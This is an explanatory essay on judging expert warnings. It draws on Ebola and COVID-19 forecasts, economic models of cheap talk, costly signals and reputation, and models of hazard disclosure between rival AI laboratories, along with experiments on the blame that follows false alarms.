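In 1976, officials at what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) refused to give a numerical estimate of the threat of swine flu. In September 2014, when Ebola was spreading in West Africa, the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The two countries had reported fewer than 19,000 cases by that date.

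It is hard to say how wrong that estimate was, because governments did do more. The evidence about experts is clearer for the COVID-19 pandemic, because researchers asked them for numerical forecasts in its first months and later compared the forecasts with what happened.

### How the CDC arrived at 1.4 million

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) describes the spreadsheet model behind the estimate. In the model, each patient incubates the virus for about six days on average and is then infectious for six days. Patients infect few people if they are in treatment units, or at home with families who take precautions such as safe burial. Patients at home without isolation infect more. In the modellers' scenarios, about four in five patients started in that last group.

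Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. There were 2,914 by the end of August, and roughly seven and a half doublings would bring the total to the model's figure of 550,000 by 20 January. Such a forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. If cases had doubled every 30 days, the same calculation would have given fewer than 80,000.

The forecast of 550,000 included only cases expected to be reported to the authorities. To account for the rest, the modellers calculated how many hospital beds Ebola patients should have been using on 28 August and compared the result with experts' estimates of the beds in use. They concluded that there were about 2.5 times as many cases as had been reported, which raised the forecast to 1.4 million. Using a single multiplier was crude. *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic*, a later study of Sierra Leone, found that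 the share of cases reported differed between districts and rose over time.

Both totals assumed no additional interventions and no change in people's behaviour. The same report calculated that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or taking precautions at home by late December. Each month's delay in starting these measures would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. Governments had just promised help, and the modellers wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as it arrived. According to the Press Herald, CDC leaders had asked Meltzer to project how bad things could get if nobody acted. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) included this condition in its text but omitted it from the headline, which read "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January".

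On 21 January, USAID (2015), the US government's aid agency, listed 8,478 reported cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone, or 18,818 in total. The estimate of 550,000 reported cases was therefore 29 times too high. The 1.4 million estimate is 74 times the reported total, but the two are not comparable because the estimate includes unreported cases.

### Did the warning defeat itself?

The CDC's estimate was plausibly a self-defeating forecast, one that fails because people act on it. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a review written after the epidemic by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that the estimate helped persuade US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. The CDC's modellers estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials had prevented 9,097 cases in Liberia between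 23 September and 31 October. If cases had kept doubling every 20 days, those 9,097 would have become about 150,000 by 20 January.

But much of the aid that followed the warning came too late to explain why the outbreak stopped growing. Liberia's outbreak peaked in September, according to *Use of Capture–Recapture to Estimate Underreporting of Ebola Virus Disease* (Gignoux, Idowu and colleagues, 2015), and the CDC published its estimate that same month. The tenth American-built treatment unit in Liberia opened on 14 January, when the country was confirming about 25 cases every three weeks.

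Most other models of the epidemic also gave totals that were too high. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, attribute this partly to people changing their behaviour as they learned of the danger, and partly to the way Ebola spreads. Most transmission occurred within immediate and extended families, so local outbreaks tended to slow after a few rounds of infection. In the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. District figures that would have shown this slowing became public only in November.

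The CDC's estimate assumed that behaviour would not change, so it was not proved wrong when Liberians began burying their dead more safely. But cases also clustered within families, which would have slowed the epidemic even if nobody had responded. The estimate was therefore probably too high even for the situation it described, though nobody can say by how much.

The low count alone is weak evidence about whether the CDC's model was sound. Suppose a listener thinks the model was equally likely to be sound or greatly exaggerated. After a large response, the chance of fewer than 20,000 reported cases might be 70% if the model was sound and 90% if it was exaggerated. The low count should then raise the listener's suspicion of exaggeration only from 50% to 56%. Similarly, warners gain no credit by saying that their warning averted the disaster, because a careless warner could say the same.

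### Scoring a warning that comes with a condition

Some parts of a conditional forecast can be checked before the response takes effect. Meltzer and colleagues compared their model's estimates with the case counts about two weeks after their data ended. The estimates were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. This is good evidence that the model can forecast two weeks ahead, but only weak evidence that it can forecast almost five months ahead, because a small error in the growth rate compounds over time. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that it might be better to stop at three months, and Chowell and colleagues would treat anything beyond a few weeks as a scenario.

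Experts can also give a separate forecast for each likely response to their warning, so that people can later score the one that applies. McAndrew and Reich collected such forecasts from American infectious-disease modellers for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). In early May 2020, the modellers jointly forecast that Texas would average 1,358 reported cases a day by mid-June if it kept lifting restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas kept lifting them, and the forecast of 1,358 was 23% too low.

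In Washington state it was less clear which forecast to score. The modellers had expected 554 cases a day if every county reopened early and 332 if not. The state then reopened 25 of its 39 counties. McAndrew and Reich treated the lower figure as the relevant one, which made the error 5% instead of 76%. To avoid this ambiguity, forecasters would have to say in advance what counts as meeting each condition.

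The best-known conditional forecast of the pandemic is *Report 9*, which Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. In it, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) calculated that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "(unlikely)" absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour. Isolating the sick and protecting the elderly would roughly halve those numbers. Much stricter measures, repeated whenever intensive care began to fill, would reduce British deaths over two years to between 5,600 and 120,000, depending on how contagious the virus was and how the government used the measures.

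The Independent's *Coronavirus*, a news report from that week, said that the largest figures applied only if governments and individuals did nothing. Healthcare Purchasing News, an American trade publication, put 2.2 million deaths in its headline as a prediction. A later academic paper, *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, listed the figures among the "initial predictions" and said the deaths were expected by mid-April. Report 9 had said that intensive care beds could run out by then, and that daily deaths would peak after about three months. Anyone who relied on the mid-April date for the deaths would have recorded a false alarm based on a prediction that Ferguson and colleagues never made.

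Nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred if Britain had done nothing, but one of Report 9's main assumptions can be checked. The report assumed that the virus would kill about 0.9% of the people it infected. By October 2020 the same team put the British figure at 1.2%, the estimate that Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) use in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The original assumption therefore did not exaggerate how deadly the virus was.

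Reassuring forecasts also depend on conditions. On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed about 20,000 if the lockdown was effective and social distancing was intense, according to *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*. The United Kingdom had more than 75,000 deaths by the end of the year, but the government had begun to relax the lockdown in May, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

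### Experts and laypeople in April 2020

Recchia and colleagues asked for forecasts without any such condition. They surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 other British residents, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. They recruited the experts, who were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, through social media. Everyone answered four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, giving for each a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

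| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Laypeople whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

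If the participants had been well calibrated, about three of each person's four ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts averaged 1.8 and the laypeople 0.5. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged 0.7, only slightly better than the rest.

Expertise helped most on questions where evidence was already available. Laypeople thought the virus was several times deadlier than it was, while experts came much closer, possibly because they had seen early published estimates. Laypeople's estimates of the number of infections were also typically off by a factor of about 25, compared with 3 for the experts. But the experts had only a small advantage in forecasting the number of deaths, which depended on the spread of the virus and the government's response over the next nine months. Their median forecast was 30,000, compared with 25,000 for the numerate laypeople,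 and both were less than half the true figure.

The survey was quick, and the experts had little reason to answer it carefully. Asking for a best estimate first also tends to make people's ranges too narrow. Except for the number of deaths, the outcomes are estimates too. The four questions overlap and concern a single pandemic, so one surprise, such as a larger second wave than people expected, could make many answers wrong at once. The survey is good evidence that these experts knew more than the public and were overconfident about COVID-19, but weaker evidence of how overconfident experts would be about the next outbreak.

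### A panel of modellers

The American panel was more specialised. Its 41 members built or interpreted models of infectious disease. McAndrew and Reich collected their forecasts in 13 weekly surveys from 18 February to 11 May 2020, and about 19 members took part each week. They gave each person's answers equal weight when combining them.

On 16 March, when COVID-19 had killed fewer than 100 people in the United States, the panel gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The death count reached 336,802. A computer model the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000. The panel's middle estimates were too low in all five surveys that asked about the year's deaths, but its range included the actual number each time. Anyone who took the panel's probabilities seriously in mid-March would have been well prepared.

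At first, the panel did worse on a much easier task, forecasting how many cases the country would report by the end of the same week. In the first four surveys, its middle estimate was on average 51% too low. Over the next nine, the errors nearly cancelled out, averaging 2.5%. The organisers had started telling participants how their earlier forecasts had turned out, and the data had also improved.

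The panel's 90% ranges for weekly cases contained the true number all 13 times. Perfectly calibrated ranges would do that about a quarter of the time, so the panel's may have been about right or slightly too wide. Its members were much less cautious individually. Recchia and colleagues examined forecasts that 18 of them made on 16 and 17 March of the number of cases by 29 March. The true number, 139,061, was higher than the maximum that 15 of the 18 had thought possible. It was also above the panel's combined 80% range, which ended at 81,500.

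Averaging therefore seems to have helped the panel by keeping the few very high estimates, which a statement that all 18 modellers could agree on would probably have left out. The combined forecast beat at least half of the individual experts on 36 of 44 questions. Weighting experts by past performance had improved the forecasts of many panels like Montserrat's, but it made no significant difference here because no one did consistently well from week to week.

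People without specialist training can also make good forecasts if they practise. In early May, the expert panel's median forecast for US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 256,000, and the median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 197,000. The experts' median was closer to the actual number, but both groups' 80% ranges included it. Recchia and colleagues mention other COVID-19 questions on which Metaculus users appear to have forecast more accurately than the modellers.

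### How much an early alarm should count

Experts underestimated COVID-19, but they do not always underestimate outbreaks. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which only 37% came within 50% of the true number of deaths. Four of seven best-case forecasts were still too high.

In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error in the same people. They interviewed 15 Ebola specialists repeatedly between late 2019 and March 2020, near the end of an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each month the specialists estimated the probability that cases in particular health districts would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20. They overestimated how many districts would reach two cases and underestimated how many would reach 20. For December they gave the district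 of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases, and it had none. For January they gave Beni no chance of reaching 20, and it had 22.

As a group, the specialists did about as well as two mathematical models, and no individual was consistently better than the group. The outbreak was already fading, which may have made small flare-ups look more likely than they were. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) also found experts and a model about equally good at forecasting the peak of hospital admissions in one influenza season, but the experts were better at judging which strain would dominate. Experts did not have a large advantage in either study over a model that had data. However, such a model may not exist at the very start of an outbreak, and McAndrew and Reich's first survey came before any large American model was public.

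Overconfidence reduces the likelihood ratio of an expert's alarm. Suppose a listener gives a new outbreak a 10% chance of becoming severe, and an expert who began with the same view now says 75%. Taken at face value, the expert's change implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27. But the British experts' 75% ranges contained the true value only about 45% of the time. If alarms were equally unreliable, the listener should go up to 45%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 7. That is still a large increase, and enough to justify many precautions. The figure of 7 is only an illustration, because it is based on one survey about one pandemic, and neither COVID-19 study covered feared outbreaks that died out, which are needed to calculate a false alarm rate.

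An expert's overconfidence is a reason to widen their range at both ends, not only to play an alarm down. Half of the British experts' estimates of deaths in 2020 were wrong by a factor of more than 2.5, so a listener who heard "30,000" should have thought that anything from 12,000 to 75,000 was quite possible, and that the true number might well lie outside even that range. The actual toll was at the upper edge of the range, so playing the alarm down would have moved listeners further from the truth.

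A second expert's warning adds less evidence than it seems to, since 15 of 18 modellers who answered separately made the same mistake about the same two weeks. The experts the public hears from may also be less reliable than those in a survey. Recchia and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts on politics who advised policymakers and spoke to the media more often were more overconfident.

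In an epidemic, new figures arrive every week, so an expert who predicts next Sunday's case count can build a track record that listeners can check within a month, long before anyone knows whether the larger warning was justified. By April 2020, someone following the American panel could have seen that its early forecasts were much too optimistic and that its later ones were better.

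## Models of warnings that cost the warner something

An expert who warns of a hazard that has never happened has no track record on it, so listeners often look at what the expert stood to gain or lose by speaking. They are usually more likely to believe someone who gave up a good job to speak out than someone who is selling a book. Economists have modelled this reasoning since the 1970s. In their models, a sacrifice can make a warning much more believable, but it is stronger evidence about the warner than about the hazard.

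### When talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) asked how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. In *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version that fits warnings well.

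Suppose an expert knows how severe a hazard is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the audience knows only that every value is equally likely. The audience wants precautions that match the severity. The expert wants precautions that exceed it by a small amount b, and the audience knows this. If the audience believed every report, an expert who had found a severity of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. The audience would learn to subtract b, the expert would exaggerate further, and soon the audience could learn nothing from exact figures.

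Vaguer statements can still inform the audience. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the expert reveals only which of several bands the severity falls into. Each band is 4b wider than the one below it. If b is 0.1, there can be at most two bands, "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. The audience then sets its precautions at the middle of the band, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who finds a severity of exactly 0.3 would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. At any other severity, the expert does better with the honest message.

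The scale can be divided into N bands only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the expert's bias. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven bands, and a bias of 0.05 allows at most three. At a bias of 0.25 or above, the audience learns nothing from what the expert says.

Because the bands widen towards the top, the expert can be more exact about small dangers than about large ones. Listeners therefore learn more when someone known to favour precautions calls a hazard mild than when the same person calls it serious. With a bias of 0.1, an expert who finds a severity of 0.95 can say only "serious", and the audience prepares for 0.65. Both sides would be better off if the expert could prove the true figure.

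Someone who wants the same precaution no matter how severe a hazard is cannot credibly say how severe it is, but may still be able to make a useful comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants to make a sale tells the buyer which of two goods is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if a campaigner wants more money spent on safety and does not mind where, listeners could believe what the campaigner says about which of two hazards is worse. Even a slight preference for spending on one of them might make the comparison unreliable, because the campaigner would then always name that hazard.

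### A sacrifice that only a sincere warner would make

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. If able people find education easier, they may be willing to get a degree that others would not find worth the effort. Employers can then infer something about ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. The degree is a costly signal, meaning that it is informative because people without the quality it indicates would not find it worth sending.

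For a warning, the hidden quality is sincere belief. Suppose an insincere warner would gain $100,000 from the attention, through speaking fees and a book, for example. A sincere warner, who thinks lives are at stake, values being heard at $1 million. If speaking is free, both will speak. If speaking means giving up $300,000 in pay, the insincere warner would lose $200,000 overall and stays silent, while the sincere one still comes out $700,000 ahead. The separating condition is

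insincere warner's gain < cost of warning < value of being heard to a sincere warner

Any cost to the warner between $100,000 and $1 million would make the warning credible, and the money does not have to help anyone. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, analyses speakers who can destroy some of their wealth as they speak, which can let them convey more than they could with words alone.

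To apply the condition, a listener has to estimate what the warner gave up. Someone who was about to retire, or had a better-paid job waiting, may have lost nothing by resigning. The sacrifice can also increase the reward. If newspapers give more coverage to people who sacrificed a lot of money, the insincere warner's gain might rise from $100,000 to $400,000, and a $300,000 sacrifice would no longer distinguish sincere warners from insincere ones.

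The condition also fails for sincere people who cannot afford to give the warning. An employee with a mortgage might believe in the hazard but say nothing because being heard is worth only $200,000 to them, less than the warning would cost. A listener can therefore conclude less from silence when a warning costs more.

### From sincere belief to the hazard

Even a perfect costly signal shows only what the warner believes. To judge how likely the hazard is, the listener also needs to know how many times more likely the warner would be to hold that belief if the hazard were real than if it were not (the likelihood ratio).

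Suppose, as before, that the expert becomes alarmed 80% of the time if a hazard is real and 10% of the time if it is not, and that the listener's prior is 1%. Suppose also that 30% of people in the expert's position would warn for attention, whatever the evidence, if they lost nothing by warning. The other 70% warn only when alarmed.

| | Warning is free | Warning costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a warning if the hazard is real | 86% | 56% |
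| Probability of a warning if it is not | 37% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.3 | 8 |
| Probability that the warner is sincere | 20% | 100% |
| Probability that the hazard is real | 2.3% | 7.5% |

The sacrifice takes the listener from strong doubt about the warner's sincerity to certainty of it, but the hazard remains improbable. The likelihood ratio has risen to 8, the ratio for the expert's honest judgement, and no sacrifice can raise it further. Giving up $900,000 would leave every figure in the right-hand column unchanged. The scientists in Guadeloupe who mistook old volcanic glass for new could have staked their careers on that judgement and still been wrong, because the glass was more than four centuries old.

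A sacrifice therefore helps most when listeners suspect a warner of bad faith. If they already accept that the expert is sincere, learning what the expert gave up should barely change their minds. They would learn more from the expert's evidence, or from how often similar experts have become alarmed without good reason.

### One alarmed employee among 5,000

Listeners usually notice a particular person only after that person has made a sacrifice. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming sincerely alarmed without cause. Even if there is no hazard, five employees will become alarmed on average, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. If each alarmed employee is willing to resign over it, the public will almost certainly see a sincere warning from someone who gave up a job.

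The news that somebody resigned is then almost no evidence that the hazard is real. Even if somebody were certain to resign when the hazard is real, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 divided by 99.3, or about 1.007.

A resignation is stronger evidence of a hazard if it comes from a small group that the listener picked out in advance. Suppose that 50 of the employees have seen the important test results, and that a real hazard would raise each person's chance of becoming alarmed from 0.1% to 1%. The probability of at least one resignation among the 50 is about 5% if there is no hazard and 39% if there is, which is about 8 times as high. But a listener who chooses the group after seeing who resigned, perhaps by deciding that only that person's team mattered, has to use all 5,000 employees in the calculation.

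The share of informed people who resign is more informative than the fact that somebody did. If all 5,000 employees have the same chances of resigning as before, 0.1% without a hazard and 1% with one, a listener should expect about five resignations in the first case and 50 in the second. Twenty resignations would favour a real hazard by 2.7 to 1, while ten would count heavily against it. Nobody knows these chances for a real company, and if resigning meant a large personal loss, many alarmed people would stay in either case. Still, a reporter who has found one worried employee could usefully ask how many colleagues saw the same evidence and what they concluded.

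These calculations assume that the employees judged independently. If one persuasive colleague convinced 15 of the 20 who resigned, there were only five independent judgements, the number that chance would produce without any hazard. The evidence would be much stronger if people in different teams had reached the same conclusion before talking to each other.

What people must give up to speak also affects who speaks. In *Selected Communication*, Stratton shows that even a small burden can change who passes on information. Sometimes the better-informed talk more and sometimes the worse-informed do, but in a model of group discussion, the tendency for the worse-informed to talk more dominates as the group grows. A large sacrifice similarly selects for people who care intensely about being heard, and they may not be the best judges of the evidence.

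An anonymous survey of everyone who has seen the evidence would avoid some of these problems. Nobody gains fame from an anonymous answer, so an insincere warner has little reason to give one, and a sincere warner does not have to give up a salary. The survey would also count the people who are not alarmed. Respondents who hope to change policy could still exaggerate, as Sobel and Crawford's expert does.

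### Experts who care how they will be judged

Most experts who warn do not resign, but they do risk their reputations. Economic models suggest that this risk sometimes keeps them honest and sometimes makes them less honest.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and can judge them only by how reliable the adviser has been. Even an adviser who means harm then has a reason to be accurate for a while, so that the listener will believe a lie when enough is at stake. A good track record on small matters is therefore less reassuring when an adviser makes an exceptional claim and would gain a great deal from it.

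An honest adviser can also have a reason to mislead. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who may be honest or biased towards one recommendation. Morris's opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. Saying so would make listeners suspect racism and discount the scientist's advice on other subjects, so the scientist may keep quiet.

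In a version about warnings, suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser has evidence that is right 75% of the time and reports it truthfully. A biased adviser always warns. If the adviser warns and the danger turns out to be real, the listener's confidence in the adviser's honesty falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased adviser was certain to warn and an honest one was not. If the danger is not real, that confidence falls to 20%. If the adviser says there is no danger, the listener becomes certain that the adviser is honest, even if disaster follows, because a biased adviser would have warned.

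An honest adviser who has seen signs of danger must therefore weigh the good a warning could do now against the influence they would lose over later decisions. Morris proves that if the later decisions matter enough, the decision maker learns nothing about the present one from what the adviser says. A possible catastrophe should matter more than almost any later decision, so an honest adviser who took it seriously would have reason to speak despite losing influence. The adviser has more reason to keep quiet about early and uncertain signs, when a warning might achieve little and they hope to be believed later.

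Listeners may suspect a campaigner of exaggerating a danger and a company's chief scientist of playing it down. A warning from the scientist is therefore better evidence than one from the campaigner, and the opposite holds for reassurance. But a statement that offends the speaker's own side may still be dishonest. The economists Chen and Ishida show in a reply to Morris that concern for reputation can also push experts to be contrarian.

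Experts may also want to look well informed, which can affect what they report even if nobody doubts their motives. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who does not know their own ability and cares only about how good an evaluator thinks their information is. The evaluator judges this by comparing what the expert said with what happened. In the simplest case there are two possible outcomes and two possible messages. If experts' evidence is right 80% of the time on average, they report it honestly only when the prior probability of the event is between 20% and 80%.

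A hazard with a prior of 1% is far outside that range. An expert who finds evidence of danger should raise the estimate from 1% to about 4%, so "no danger" still has a 96% chance of being right. An expert who wants to look accurate will therefore say "no danger" whatever the evidence shows, and listeners will learn nothing from the statement. Such an expert would report danger honestly only if the evidence were right more than 99% of the time.

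This gives listeners a reason to be careful about what they infer when experts agree that an improbable hazard is not a concern. If an expert with a lot to lose warns of such a hazard anyway, either the evidence is unusually strong or the expert cares about something besides looking accurate.

More detailed reports do not fully solve the problem. When evidence varies in strength, experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples want to shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information. Experts who know how good they are may instead exaggerate to show their confidence. In a related model from the same authors' *Professional advice*, an expert can in effect send at most two different messages, and experts who speak in turn end up following each other. Collecting answers privately, as the scientists on Montserrat did,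 prevents this herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that a suitable payment scheme could restore honest reporting.

In these models, the evaluator eventually finds out what happened, but the audience for a warning about an unprecedented hazard may never know, especially if it takes precautions. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) examines an expert who recommends a reform that the client may later cancel, after which nobody can tell whether the advice was good. The chance of cancellation encourages less well-informed experts to recommend the reform more often. Experts can similarly warn more freely when their mistakes would stay hidden. The models also assume that audiences judge experts by Bayes' rule. Real audiences may blame an expert whose warning proves wrong more or less than the evidence justifies, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

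### Warnings between rival AI laboratories

When a company warns about its own technology, competitors may suspect a commercial motive. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a programme to help others repair the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that the chief executive of its rival OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

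*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses this kind of suspicion. In the model, two competing AI laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

The first result is a trap in which each laboratory waits for too high a risk before acting, because it fears losing its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then do not lead the two to act together. For example, suppose a safety project costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion. A laboratory with no competitor should start the project once the probability of the loss exceeds 5%. If the delay would also give a rival a lead worth $5 billion, that threshold rises to 30%. A warning that raised both laboratories' estimates of the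 probability from 2% to 15% would then change nothing, although each would act if it could be sure that the other would too.

The paper's second result is that a rival will trust a laboratory's evidence less if it suspects the laboratory of showing only the most alarming part, as a laboratory may be tempted to do when it wants the rival to take a risk seriously. The reason is the same as with the 5,000 employees. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of giving an alarming result by luck. Even if the system is safe, the probability of at least one alarming result is 64%. If the laboratory publishes one alarming result and the rival does not know how many tests there were, the rival should hardly react. If the laboratory had announced in advance a single test that detects a real danger 80% of the time, the same result would have had a likelihood ratio of 16.

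Selective disclosure can thus make a true warning less believable, even when every published result is genuine. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This condition is hard to meet because the leading laboratory may find a danger long before anyone else can check it.

A laboratory may withhold a warning even when it can prove the hazard. In Ding's model, a laboratory can verify the hazard to everyone's satisfaction, but its warning also suggests that it has made progress, since advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often. A rival may then speed up its own research to catch up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold their findings more often. In one numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard report it, compared with 28% of the others, and the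 rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and laboratories report more often overall.

Ding's model also includes a case in which a costly warning reveals more than the warner's belief. A laboratory that gets no reward for reporting, bears the costs itself and would suffer in any accident will report only if it expects the protective measures to reduce the risk by more than the rival's haste increases it. The model assumes that the laboratory judges this correctly, so its warnings make an accident less likely. If an outsider rewards reporting, a warning is weaker evidence that the risk will fall. In the numerical example, a small reward prompts useful warnings and roughly doubles the reduction in risk, but a large one provokes so much racing that warnings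 make an accident more likely.

An actual accident might not end the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would change little unless it led governments to alter the competitors' incentives, for example by making them liable for harm. Such a disaster could even speed up the race if each competitor trusts itself more than its rival. In another model, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, competitors race to certain disaster when trust is low, but when trust is intermediate they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Both models simplify the players, and nobody has tested their results against the behaviour of real laboratories. However, they suggest that a laboratory could believe a warning completely and still not act on it.

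### Raising the price of a false statement

A resignation costs an honest warner as much as a dishonest one. It would be better to find costs that fall mainly on people who say something false. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, presents a study of how governments and companies can make their statements about AI more credible. The study sorts costly signals into four types:

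| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | A company publicly promises to test its models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | A government invests in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, after the statement | A company submits to continuing checks on its AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some later | A company invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

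The study is about intentions, such as whether a government will keep its promise on military AI, but an expert giving a warning could use the same methods. Giving up a salary is a sunk cost. An expert who publicly names the findings that would make them withdraw a warning is tying their own hands, because listeners will notice if those findings appear and the expert keeps giving the warning. A laboratory that lets outsiders inspect its test records every month is taking on an instalment cost.

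A penalty for lying can separate sincere from insincere warners at a lower cost than a sacrifice. Suppose employees who describe a danger must sign a statement about what they saw and pay $1 million if it proves to be a lie. If investigators would expose 20% of lies, lying costs $200,000 on average, more than the $100,000 the insincere warner would gain. An honest employee whose account is accurate pays nothing, whereas the sacrifice would have cost $300,000. The listener also learns something about the evidence, because the penalty applies to what employees say they saw and not to how strongly they feel about it.

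A penalty for lying works only for statements that someone can check. An investigator can find out whether a test took place and what it recorded, but not whether "this technology could kill millions" is a lie. Morris similarly distinguishes hard information, which an adviser can later prove, from soft information, which rests on an expert's judgement. If advisers could prove afterwards what they had observed, they would tell the truth to protect their reputations. A warner can therefore gain credibility by separating the checkable facts from the judgement based on them, and accepting a penalty for lying about the facts.

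Companies' promises need the same scrutiny. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot on its own signal ethical intent, because a signal has to accompany ethical behaviour reliably. One of Rosenstock's tests is how hard the signal is to fake. Almost any company can publish a set of principles, but a good result in an audit that somebody else designed is harder to fake. Rosenstock also points out that a signal may cost a company so much that it could not compete.

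CSET adds that costly signals are noisy, that some are unintentional, and that companies and governments may see their costs differently. Openness can also conflict with privacy and security, since the details that would let outsiders verify a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it.

Penalties can also silence honest people. If an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that investigators will mistake an honest error for a lie, the expected cost of a $1 million penalty is $100,000. An employee who values being heard at less than $100,000 will say nothing, even if their account is true. The penalty would deter fewer honest people if it applied only to deliberate lies and an independent body had to prove that the employee lied.

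## Experiments on the blame that follows a failed warning

Even an expert who correctly gives a disaster a 5% chance will usually look wrong afterwards, because about 19 times out of 20 the disaster will not happen. The expert may then be blamed for frightening people and wasting money. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, that tested whether the prospect of such blame makes people reluctant to warn. It is a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, and no journal seems to have published it. Caviola's publication list names journals for many other papers but not for this one, and a co-author's CV (Lewis, 2025) does not list it among the publications.

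### Warning publicly or anonymously

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a new, extremely dangerous virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted. The warning was well worth giving, because even if "millions" means only two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each.

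Half the participants read that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the named group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average, and the anonymous group at 5.25. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. So publicity made people less willing to warn, though the named group still leaned slightly towards warning. The researchers also told everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, which a real anonymous expert cannot count on.

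In another study, 539 Americans were asked to imagine warning of a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were nearly equal. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of their monthly income to warn anonymously. The average was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. Fear of blame was also higher for the unlikely storm (4.39 against 3.65). The low probability may not fully explain these differences, because the unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, and a warning of 100 million deaths may sound alarmist at any probability. The 381 Chinese participants who answered the same questions were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

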